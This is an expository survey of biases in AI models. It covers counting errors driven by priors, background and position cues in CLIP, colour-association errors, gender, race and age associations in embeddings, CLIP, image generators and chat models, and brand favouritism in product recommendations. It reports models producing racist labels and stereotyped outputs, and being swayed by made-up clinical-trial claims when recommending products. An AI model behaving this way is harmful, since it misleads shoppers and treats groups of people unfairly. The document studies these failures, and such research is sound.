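Models give the familiar answer even when the question doesn't name the subject. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words such as "parrot" in the questions with "animal", and the results hardly changed. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Both results suggest that the model recognises the subject from the picture and then gives the number of parts it usually has. Names can still reduce accuracy, which fell by a further 2 to 6 points when Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name into the altered pictures.

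The model often contains the information it needs to answer correctly. In most of these models, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model uses them to write the answer. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoders' output, and it got the number of legs right 95% of the time. Alzahrani and colleagues studied attention, which determines how much each part of the picture contributes to the answer. In two models they examined, the parts to be counted received 20% and 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Increasing that attention raised accuracy by only 3.3 points on average, so weak attention explains some of the failure but probably not most of it.

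Researchers disagree about how much of this expectation comes from the language model. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) compared a vision-language model with a language model that received no picture. The text-only model did badly on visual tasks, and the paper concludes that language habits contribute little. But this comparison measures how often those habits give the right answer. A strong habit would lower the score on pictures where the usual answer is wrong, so a low score doesn't show that the habit is weak.

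*VoCoT* (2024) replaced photographs with black rectangles in a related test. In 26% of cases, a model that reasoned only in text still answered that the described arrangement existed, and it was right in 54% of those, slightly better than chance.

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) estimates more directly how much of each answer comes from the picture and how much from language habits, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out credit. Across nine models, answers that relied more on language were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.57. Fine-tuning models to rely less on language raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points. However, the test pictures conflict with common sense, so relying on language lowers accuracy more than it would with ordinary photographs.

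### Reasoning and newer models

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which might help them count properly. Vo and colleagues found that on part of their test, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell as it got longer still. Letting o4-mini crop and enlarge pictures raised its score only from 23% to 25%, partly because it used these tools on fewer than a third of the questions. GPT-5 and Grok-4, released later in 2025, did about as badly as the original five models.

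Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off for their main test, so 49.5% may understate what the models can do. When they switched it on for four open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.8 points. Warning the models that some pictures might contain unrealistic numbers added 4.3 points across all 16 models. Neither change brought the models close to human accuracy.

The 16 models include two commercial ones from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. The best open model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, got 64.6% of the altered pictures right. The reasoning experiment covered only open models, so it doesn't show how much reasoning would help the two commercial ones.

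There are some signs of improvement. In *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, Batra (2025) drew a six-legged cat, a two-striped shoe, a seven-striped American flag and a board with five chess pieces, and Gemini 3 Pro counted all four correctly. But the drawings were simple, the cat had the words "Count carefully!" written underneath, and all four had plain backgrounds, which helped the models in the study by Vo and colleagues.

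GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score higher than their 2025 predecessors on *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a broader test of visual weaknesses. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) finds that larger models can often override a misleading expectation in simple cases, while smaller ones continue to follow it. It recommends testing stronger models on incomplete or ambiguous pictures. These results suggest that newer models are better at noticing obvious exceptions, but CounterCount shows that even clear exceptions still caused many errors in 2026, at least when models answered without reasoning.

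### Backgrounds as clues

Grass can help a model recognise a dog, but relying on it can cause mistakes when the dog is somewhere else. The CounterAnimal dataset divides photographs of 45 kinds of animal into those taken in a typical habitat and those with an unusual background. According to *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP models did reasonably well on the typical photographs and significantly worse on the others. The background may not account for the whole difference, because the two groups contain different photographs, not edited copies of the same ones, and an animal in an unusual place could also be in an unusual pose or partly hidden. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that, for some models, backgrounds alone cannot explain the gap.

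In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked models different questions about the same photographs. They started with 50 questions about objects that fitted the scene, such as whether a baseball field contained a bat. They then asked about unlikely objects that were present, such as a vehicle, or likely objects that were absent, such as a sheep in a field with a cow. Four models, including GPT-5, scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the new ones. The score combines missed objects with false alarms, and guessing would give about 50. GPT-5 missed a prominent train in an office in one example and reported a nonexistent ball on a baseball field in another.

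Li and colleagues explain this with the same kind of calculation used for the blurred dog. A train is very unlikely in an office, and a ball is very likely on a baseball field.

Visual difficulty could also explain some of the drop, although they rule it out because the photographs are identical. A vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be smaller or harder to see than the bat, and a sheep is easier than a truck to confuse with a cow. Their full test of 2,000 questions, on which GPT-5 scored 78.6, has a similar weakness because the objects that are present come from the smaller half of those in each picture. The scene probably causes part of the drop, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

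Related objects can act as clues in the same way. Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) asked models what several scenes had in common in *What's in Common?* and found that the models named more objects that weren't there when the scenes contained similar things. The researchers suggest that the models may rely on which objects appeared together in training, but they did not check this against the training data.

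### The purple lemon

CLIP can also attach a correct feature to the wrong object. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) showed it a picture of a lemon next to an aubergine and asked for the colour of each in turn. CLIP chose purple for the lemon and yellow for the aubergine.

To test this systematically, Yamada and colleagues placed pairs of fruit and vegetables side by side in 494 pictures and had CLIP choose the colour of one item from five options. CLIP was almost always right when a picture contained a single object. With two objects, its accuracy fell below the 20% expected from guessing, and in about 80% of cases it chose the colour of the other object.

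When a picture shows a lemon and an aubergine, CLIP matches it better to "purple lemon" than to "yellow lemon", an error called concept association bias. CLIP compares the whole picture with the whole caption without reliably tracking which feature belongs to which object. Because lemons are so closely associated with yellow, the word "lemon" already accounts for the yellow fruit. Adding "yellow" therefore improves the match little, whereas adding "purple" accounts for some of the aubergine.

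Yamada and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the fruit unnatural colours, such as a red lemon and a green aubergine. CLIP then picked between the two colours almost at random. It detected both colours but couldn't match them to the right objects, and no familiar association favoured the wrong one. CLIP also made the same kind of association error with parts, such as the wheels of a car and the leaves of a plant. In a sample of 100 wrong answers about colour in ordinary photographs, roughly half fitted the pattern.

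The training objective seems to matter. To compare models, Yamada and colleagues used the score

(*A*<sub>other</sub> − *A*<sub>right</sub> + 1) / 2,

where *A*<sub>right</sub> is how often the model names the colour of the object in question and *A*<sub>other</sub> how often it names the colour of the other one. A score of 1 means that the model always swaps the colours, and 0 means that it never does. Models trained to match pictures with captions had the highest scores. Those trained to write text had lower ones, and OFA, which learned only by predicting text, showed almost no effect. These models also differ in design and data, so the comparison suggests a cause without proving it.

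Newer models that combine an image encoder with a language model still have a related problem. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) tested such models on single letters on coloured backgrounds and found that they often confuse an object's colour with the colour around it.

### Objects away from the centre

*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reused the furniture photographs from What'sUp, including the dog on the table, which helped to reveal another weakness. This time the question was easier, asking only what was in the picture. The four options were the small object, the piece of furniture, both, or something unrelated. An object on a table is usually near the centre of these photographs, and one beside or under it is not.

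All 17 CLIP-type models did worse when the object was off-centre, by 17.5 to 56 percentage points. One OpenCLIP model fell from 65.7% to 10.5%, which is well below chance because it tended to choose the furniture alone. So some of these models detect a dog better on a table, where dogs are rare, than in its usual place on the floor.

Objects under a table can be dark or partly hidden, so Chew and colleagues repeated the test with small pictures pasted onto patterned backgrounds. They kept the objects the same size and changed only their position. The two OpenCLIP models they plotted still did worse when the objects were away from the centre.

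Models plausibly learn little about the edges of pictures because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Chew and colleagues didn't test this by retraining a model on differently framed pictures, but they did find a step where the information is lost. Many CLIP models divide a picture into patches, compute a list of numbers for each, and combine these into one summary list. The patch lists still contained information about objects near the edge, but the summary often didn't. When they broke down the summary of the dog photograph into familiar words, "dog" was among the strongest when the dog was in the centre and disappeared when she was at the edge.

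Drawing a red outline around the dog brought the word back, though weakly. Automatically drawing red boxes around every object raised one model's off-centre score by 40 points but lowered another's by 10. A company that uses CLIP to search its photos would therefore have to test this fix on its own model first.

### When these errors matter

Strong expectations help a model with most everyday pictures. If a sofa hides two of a dog's legs, "four" is still the best answer to how many legs the dog has. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* points out that the associations that cause errors on unusual pictures also supply much of a model's general knowledge, so suppressing them could make the model worse overall.

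The errors matter most when someone uses a model to find exceptions. Suppose a furniture factory photographs 1,000 chairs, of which ten are missing a leg. A model that answers "four legs" every time is correct for 99% of the chairs but finds none of the faulty ones. CounterCount's results for missing parts make this a realistic concern. However, Alzahrani and colleagues tested general-purpose models on generated pictures, and a factory would probably use a system trained for inspection.

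Models can make similar mistakes when they measure things. *From Indoor to Open World* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the length of a bed in a miniature room. The model answered 1.9 metres, the length of an ordinary double bed, and gave the same answer when a real cat in the picture made the scale obvious. Models may misread technical drawings in the same way, and *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) tests this by reversing a single arrow in software diagrams. An engineer who asks a model to check such a diagram needs to know what it shows, even if it differs from most diagrams of its kind.

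Telling models to look carefully gives limited protection against visual errors. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) found that warnings did not remove the errors caused by an optical illusion, even though the models contained accurate information about the picture. It calls for wider checks before people rely on models' visual judgements in medicine, manufacturing and measurement.

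Some users cannot check the picture themselves. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a visually impaired person who asks an assistant to tell apart two medicines in similar packaging. If the assistant names the more familiar one, the person could take the wrong drug or dose. The paper proposes using a separate object detector to confirm that the item is there, but warns that backgrounds and neighbouring objects can mislead detectors too.

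## Which gender and race associations have models learned?

A model that learns to link lemons with yellow can learn in the same way to link women with families, or Middle Eastern men with terrorism. Researchers have measured such links since about 2016, first in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, and later in CLIP, image generators and chatbots. Researchers still use the test they designed for the earliest models, although those models are now obsolete.

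### A test borrowed from psychology

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how fast people sort words into paired categories. People are much faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairs are swapped. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of how strongly people link the paired ideas.

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) adapted the Implicit Association Test to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs such as word2vec assign to words. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures the association between two words by the cosine similarity of their lists instead of by reaction time. *Science* published the final version in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like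 biases*.

The test needs four sets of words. *X* and *Y* are the things to compare, such as flowers and insects, and *A* and *B* are the attributes, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Every flower and insect *w* first gets a score:

*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean<sub>*a*∈*A*</sub> cos(*w*, *a*) − mean<sub>*b*∈*B*</sub> cos(*w*, *b*).

The first term is the word's average similarity to the pleasant words, and the second is its average similarity to the unpleasant ones. A positive score means that the word is closer to the pleasant words. The effect size then compares the two groups:

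*d* = [mean<sub>*x*∈*X*</sub> *s*(*x*, *A*, *B*) − mean<sub>*y*∈*Y*</sub> *s*(*y*, *A*, *B*)] / SD<sub>*w*∈*X*∪*Y*</sub> *s*(*w*, *A*, *B*).

The numerator is the average flower's score minus the average insect's score. The denominator is the standard deviation of all the scores, which measures how widely they spread. If two flowers score 0.2 and 0.1 and two insects score −0.1 and −0.2, the averages differ by 0.30, the standard deviation is about 0.16, and *d* is about 1.9. The highest possible value is 2. Dividing by the standard deviation makes *d* a measure of how cleanly the groups separate rather than how far apart they are, so *d* would still be 1.9 if all four scores were ten times smaller.

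To check that a result isn't due to chance, the test splits the flower and insect words into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference between the groups is larger than the original difference.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied this method to GloVe, a set of word embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl text. They took their word lists from earlier psychological studies so that they couldn't pick words to get the result they expected.

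| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Men with mathematics, women with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Men with science, women with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

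The human and GloVe associations run in the same direction in every row, but their sizes aren't comparable, because the human figures depend on how much people vary and the GloVe figures on how much words vary. GloVe's 1.81 for careers therefore doesn't mean that its gender bias is stronger than that of the 38,797 people who took the human version of the test.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also tested names from a field experiment in which economists answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 CVs that were identical except for the name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. In GloVe, the European American names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50.

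A variant of the test scores each occupation by how much closer it is to female words than to male words. Across 50 occupations, this score correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in US labour statistics. For 50 first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jamie, the correlation with census data was 0.84. GloVe had therefore learned facts about who does which job, as well as attitudes that statistics cannot confirm.

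### From words to pictures

Text spells out many stereotypes, so it was less obvious that a model could learn them from pictures alone. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2021) tested two models from 2020 that were trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million web pictures, without labels or captions. iGPT learned by predicting the next pixel, and SimCLRv2 learned by matching altered copies of the same picture. Steed and Caliskan used the same formula, with pictures in place of words.

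Eight of 15 associations known from tests on people appeared in at least one of the two models. Both models linked men with careers and women with family, with effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.74. Both also linked white people with tools and Black people with weapons. Only iGPT associated pleasantness more with lighter faces than with darker ones (1.26) and more with thin people than with fat people (1.67).

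The count of eight includes the test of flowers and insects and counts the weapon test twice, once with modern weapons, so it covers six distinct associations about people. Steed and Caliskan also used a lenient threshold, at which about one in ten tests would come out positive even without a real association. With 15 tests on each of two models, chance would produce about three positive results. There were 13, so chance can't explain most of them.

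Neither model showed the best-known racial association, in which white faces are linked with pleasantness more strongly than Black faces are. The effect was slightly in the opposite direction. With only six pictures per group, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The weapon tests used equally few pictures, so their effect sizes are also imprecise.

Steed and Caliskan suggest that the models learned from how people appear in web photographs. Earlier studies of image collections had found that men appeared more often with suits and ties, and women more often with flowers.

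Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, later ran 26 such tests on 131 CLIP models. About 79% of the 3,406 results showed associations in the same direction as people's. This percentage doesn't measure prejudice, because some tests involve flowers and insects, and a link between women and pleasantness also counts as a match. The choice of training data predicted the strength of the associations better than any other feature of the models, and model design made little difference.

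### OpenAI's audit of CLIP

OpenAI published its own tests of CLIP in *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021). The model labeled 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces sorted by race, gender and age. For each photograph, it had to pick the best of 21 labels. Fourteen correctly described some group, such as people of a particular race and gender. Three were about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

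| Group in the photograph | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave non-human labels to about one in seven images of Black people, nearly twice the rate for any other group. These labels repeat an old racist insult that likens Black people to animals. CLIP also gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of images of men and 9.8% of images of women.

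White people had the highest rate of crime labels, which doesn't fit the usual American stereotype. The list of labels may be the reason. CLIP chooses a crime label only when it scores higher than the other 20, so if a group's own label fits poorly, more of its photographs will get wrong labels. According to a later paper on CLIP, *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the audit found that CLIP applied the label "white" to white people less readily than it applied other racial labels to the groups they name. This could explain the high rate without any special link between white people and crime.

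A further experiment shows how much the list of labels matters. CLIP had given crime-related or non-human labels to 35% of children aged three to nine. When Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child" to the list, the share fell to 4.3% without any change to the model. For people in their twenties, the share hardly changed.

The audit also covered photographs of members of the US Congress. CLIP's highest-scoring labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". Labels with much lower scores included "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A product that displays only the top label would hide these associations, but they could still affect a search for "housekeeper" in a large archive.

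### Race and gender together

Testing race and gender separately can miss stereotypes about groups such as Indian women. Hamidieh and colleagues compiled 374 words, from "ambitious" to "terrorist", and used four versions of CLIP to find the 100 FairFace pictures that best matched each word. In OpenCLIP, trained on LAION data, more than half of the pictures for "homemaker" showed Indian women. The pictures for "CEO" showed mainly white men, and those for "terrorist" showed mostly Middle Eastern men.

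The top 100 are the highest-scoring faces in a very large set. A fairly small difference in average scores can be enough for one group to fill the top 100, so the results are better evidence of what a search would return than of how a typical face scores.

To summarise the results, Hamidieh and colleagues used normalised entropy,

*E* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub> / ln *n*,

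where *n* is the number of groups and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is group *i*'s share of the 100 pictures. The value is 1 if every group has an equal share and 0 if all the pictures show one group. A split of 90 men to 10 women gives 0.47.

One of the four models, DebiasCLIP, was trained further to remove gender bias. It had the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias. OpenAI's CLIP associated "ambitious" and "rich" more with East Asian faces than with white ones, while DebiasCLIP associated these words much more strongly with white faces. The association between Middle Eastern men and "terrorist" also grew. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer use one clue relies more on the others.

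This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. DebiasCLIP and the OpenAI model use different image encoders, so some of the racial difference may have existed before the gender debiasing. A fair test would measure the same model before and after debiasing.

### Age and gender in online media

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) compared the ages of women and men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos with US census data. The images and videos covered 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". The census shows no clear difference in age between working women and working men.

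Women looked younger than men on every platform. Some of the difference could come from make-up, photo filters or the judgement of the people who estimated the ages, but the gap also appeared when the researchers knew the true ages. Female celebrities were 6.5 years younger than male ones in pictures from the film database IMDb and about three years younger on Wikipedia. These pictures are accurate about the people in them but misrepresent women in general, because the entertainment industry and its audiences favour young actresses.

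The census doesn't publish ages by both gender and occupation, so the researchers compared whole industries. Working women in sales, production and services were older than working men in every census year they examined, but in Google Images the men were older. The gap was larger for jobs with higher status and pay, although the correlations were weak, at around 0.1.

Text has a similar pattern. In GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI language model, categories more closely associated with men were also more closely associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models gave similar results. In census data, however, an occupation's share of women had no correlation with the median age of its workers.

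Guilbeault and colleagues then had a chatbot model, GPT-4o mini, write CVs for 54 occupations in June 2024. The female and male names were similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The women in the CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. When the model scored the CVs out of 100, older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men. Men also gained only slightly more from age than women did, about one point over 25 years.

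### Recent image generators

Results for image generators depend heavily on the baseline. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) produced 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available generators. On average, the share of women in the pictures was 20 to 31 percentage points lower than in US labour statistics, depending on the generation.

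The models also underrepresented women in jobs held mostly by women. Women make up 92% of US hair stylists but only 31% of those drawn by SDXL, the third generation, and 74% of teachers but 17% of those drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1. Nearly half of US scientists are women, but only 1% to 18% of those in the pictures were. The newest of the four models, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, did better on mostly female jobs but drew 98% of pilots as men, up from 80–88% in the earlier models.

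Software classified each picture as showing a man or a woman. One of the researchers checked 50 pictures and agreed with the software's label on 48. A check this small can't rule out errors for particular occupations, but errors would have to be very common to produce gaps of 60 points.

The same software classified about 59% of the people in the pictures as white and fewer than 1% as Indian. Gupta and Brown didn't compare these percentages with the workforce, so the percentages don't show which groups are over-represented.

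*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reaches a different result for mostly female jobs. Across 75 professions, generators overstated the share of men in mostly male jobs by about 12 percentage points compared with US data, but roughly matched the data for mostly female jobs. The two studies tested different models and jobs, and Gupta and Brown found that even the wording of a request can change the result considerably. In both studies, the models drew too many men in mostly male jobs, but the result for mostly female jobs seems to depend on the generator.

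### Recent chat models

Developers train chat models to avoid prejudiced answers, so researchers often test them indirectly. One method asks a chatbot to assign each word in a mixed list to one of two groups. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the score is the sum of two proportions minus 1. If a model assigns 90% of the career words to men and 80% of the family words to women, it scores 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. Random sorting would average zero. The paper's main finding is that letting a model reason before it answers lowers the score for some stereotypes.

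*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the same approach on seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but when they had to sort words, they mostly assigned negative words to "transgender" and positive ones to "cisgender", in both English and Spanish. A forced choice like this can reveal a link, but it doesn't show how often the link affects ordinary conversations.

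Associations can also influence a model's guess about a person's gender when they have little to do with that person. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested nine language models on sentences that mentioned something stereotypically female without the person taking part in it (an invented example is someone walking past a ballet school). The share of "female" guesses rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the concepts tested, including male ones, the average shift was about three-quarters as large as when the person did take part. The 14.2% baseline also suggests that the models tend to assume a person is male when the text gives no clue.

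Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten leading chat models to imagine who had written childlike sentences, such as one about a favourite doll. All ten mostly gave the stereotypical gender, but some made more exceptions for feminine sentences and others for masculine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro went against the stereotype for 31% of the feminine sentences but only 1% of the masculine ones, while Mistral Small 4 did so for 16% and 39%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 did so for around 10% of each.

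In the same study, Bolzoni and Capraro asked models whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.10 for abusing a man and 1.04 for abusing a woman. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar gap for abuse but none for torture. Llama 4 Scout always answered 1 and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7, whoever the victim was. They asked each question 50 times in the same words, so the results may not hold for other wordings.

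These results are weak evidence about web data, because alignment training also shapes a chat model's answers. Capraro co-wrote an earlier study of OpenAI models that found similar patterns and attributed an asymmetry in the sentence task to alignment training rather than the corpus.

### Do the associations only describe society?

A common defence of these models is that they simply reflect the world. If most nurses are women, a model that links nursing with women has learned a fact. The correlation of 0.90 between GloVe and labour statistics suggests that many of its occupational associations are of this kind. Such facts are also useful in translation. A program translating from a language without gendered pronouns may have to choose between "he" and "she" for a nurse, and "she" will be right more often. Guilbeault and colleagues note that some psychologists similarly argue that human stereotypes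 would not have spread so widely if they didn't capture something observable.

Correcting the model also means choosing what it should show instead, and no choice is neutral. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) counted any significant departure from equal numbers of men and women as bias, and found one in more than 110 of 120 cases. A generator that matched the real nursing workforce would fail this test, and one that passed by drawing half of all surgeons as women could give the impression that an existing inequality had disappeared. One view is that the remedy is to change society, and that the model's output will then change too.

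Caliskan-Islam and colleagues accept part of this argument. They define bias as prior information, which any intelligent system needs, and prejudice as bias with harmful consequences. A formula can't separate the two because the difference depends on whether the bias harms people.

The argument works best for the ranking of occupations, but a high correlation only shows that a model puts jobs in roughly the right order. If a generator halved the share of women in every job, its correlation with the statistics would still be perfect. Gupta and Brown's figures show that errors of this size occur. Captions can be inaccurate too. In LAION-400M, Hamidieh and colleagues found that 69% of the gendered pronouns in captions with the word "nurse" were female, while women make up 87% of registered nurses in the United States. The comparison is rough, since a pronoun in a caption may refer to a patient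 and LAION isn't limited to the United States, but it gives no reason to assume that captions match the workforce.

Age is a clearer counterexample, because online images reverse the real age pattern in some industries. Other associations could not be based on any fact, such as European American names being more pleasant than African American ones, or the label "gorilla" for Black people.

Online images can also change what people believe. In an experiment with 459 Americans, Guilbeault and colleagues had some participants search Google for pictures of occupations and upload one for each. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age of workers in that job to be 1.75 years lower than a control group did. Participants chose their own pictures, so earlier beliefs could explain part of this. But the age gap was larger than among control participants who already thought of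 the job as female. If such beliefs influence whom employers hire, distorted images could help make the workforce resemble them.

Even an accurate average can lead to unfair treatment of an individual, as when a hiring tool marks down men who apply for nursing jobs. The harm is greater with crime. Suppose 2% of one group and 1% of another have committed some offence. A model that links the first group more strongly with the offence has learned a true difference, but a shop that stopped everyone in that group on this basis would be wrong about 98% of them.

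*DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its test of vision-language models around this distinction. It counts a harmful judgement about a particular person without enough evidence as bias, but not a model's having learned that women wear skirts more often than men. One question shows a person whom the police stopped outside a supermarket and asks whether that person committed a crime. The only correct answer is "cannot determine", whatever the crime statistics for the person's group.

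## Do models favour some brands over others?

Brand favouritism is a tendency to recommend or praise a product because of its brand, beyond what the facts about the product support. A model may have learned that Nike sells more running shoes than its rivals, but this doesn't make a Nike shoe the best one for a given runner. Recommending a famous brand isn't always favouritism, because that brand may make the better product. The clearest test is to give a model products described with the same facts, change only the brand names, and see whether its recommendation changes.

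Even this test shows only whether the name affects the choice, not whether the preference is unfair. A shopper can learn something from a familiar name that the description leaves out, such as that the company has been around for years and will probably honour its guarantee, so people can still disagree about how much the name should matter.

### Global and local brands

Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024), in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, tested GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on brands of shoes, clothing, drinks and electronics. In the first experiment, the models chose a positive, negative or neutral word to complete a sentence about a brand. For shoes from "Nike (a global brand)", the options might be "fashionable", "unfashionable" and "alright". Other sentences named small brands, such as Jmofs from Nigeria, and labelled them as local. The researchers also reversed the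 task, giving the model the word and asking it to choose the brand.

All four models linked global brands with positive words and local brands with negative ones, but often weakly. Kendall's τ measures the strength of this link, from 0 if the type of brand and the tone of the word are unrelated to 1 if they match perfectly. When the models chose the word, τ ranged from 0.055 for Mistral to 0.185 for GPT-4o. When they chose the brand, it ranged from 0.037 for Gemma to 0.490 for Mistral.

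When the sentences mentioned only "a global brand" or "a local brand" instead of names, the bias was stronger in most cases. For GPT-4o, τ rose from 0.143 to 0.394 when it chose the word and from 0.058 to 0.570 when it chose the brand. Since the bias grew without the names, the rarity of names like Jmofs can't explain it. The models seem to have learned a general link between "local" and "worse". But the sentences contained no facts about the products, so this experiment doesn't show how the models would treat two equally good shoes.

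In the second experiment, a user wanted gifts for two friends, one in a high-income country and one in a low-income country, and asked whether each should get a luxury or non-luxury brand. In the third, a user named their own country and chose between a global and a local brand at the same price.

| Model | Luxury gift for the friend in the richer country | Luxury gift for the friend in the poorer country | Local brand for a user who names their country |
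|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 2% | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-7B | 100% | 16% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 12% | 76% |

The question named no brands, so the gift results show a stereotype about countries more than favouritism towards any company. Mentioning the two friends side by side may have encouraged the models to treat them differently, even though the question allowed the same type of gift for both. Asking about each friend separately might have produced a smaller gap.

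When users named their country, three of the four models mostly recommended the local brand, the reverse of the first experiment. Marketing researchers call this a country-of-origin effect. The effect also depended on the product. GPT-4o chose local brands for shoes 99% of the time but global brands for electronics 98% of the time.

The country where a model was developed may also affect which brands it favours. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked three families of models more than 2,000 questions on ten topics. The American models, GPT and Gemini, clearly favoured American brands and culture, while the Chinese model, DeepSeek, was more balanced.

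### Skincare products with identical facts

Shoppers can't easily judge a face cream before they buy it, so they rely heavily on reputation. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) used skincare to test GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in English and Chinese. Each list contained one product from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, ingredients, number of reviews and 4.5-star rating.

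The three models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. A model that ignored the names would have recommended it in about 10% of them. A smaller test with USB cables and batteries gave the same result, so the effect isn't limited to products that are hard to judge.

The advantage shrank quickly once the facts about the products differed. When an invented brand was clearly better than the real one, the models chose the real brand only 3% of the time. Even with the smallest improvement that Chu and Hou tested, the invented brand won 64% to 80% of head-to-head comparisons, depending on whether the improvement was in its rating, price, ingredient list or number of reviews. They estimate that a rating 0.075 stars higher would be enough for the invented brand to win half the time.

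That estimate is an average across models that differed widely. Given the smallest improvement in the invented brand's rating, GPT chose it 92% of the time, Gemini 83% and Claude only 22%. Claude never chose it more than about 43% of the time on rating alone, however large the advantage.

In another part of this first experiment, product quality explained 82% of the variation in the rankings and brand only 1.2%. This is consistent with the real brand's perfect record, because the products now differed widely in quality, which left less of the variation for brand to explain. Among medium-quality products, real brands still had an average rank of 1.5 out of 10, compared with 5.6 for invented ones.

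The second experiment again kept the facts equal but added marketing language to one invented brand. Claims of scientific evidence, such as made-up clinical trials, let it beat the real brand 73% of the time, up from about 4%. Made-up customer testimonials worked 51% of the time, and warnings that stock was running out only 12%. Chu and Hou calculate that the scientific claims helped the brand as much as an extra 0.17 stars would have. Stronger claims raised the success rate further with GPT but lowered it from 55% to 9% with Claude.

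The third experiment had several invented brands make scientific claims at once.

| Invented brands making scientific claims | Share of recommendations for the real brand |
|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 100% |
| 1 of 9 | 19.8% |
| 3 of 9 | 55.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 75.4% |
| 9 of 9 | 93.8% |

The first brand to make such claims won about 80% of the recommendations. When all nine made them, the claims no longer distinguished the products, and each invented brand won less than 1% on average. But invented brands that made no claims while others did won none, so each company still had a reason to make them.

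### Real product pages

Real products rarely have identical facts, so Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) used product pages from companies' own websites in *The Popular Get More Popular*. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked five pages for each of 24 questions from the Italian market, without searching the web. The researchers changed the names on only one of the five pages.

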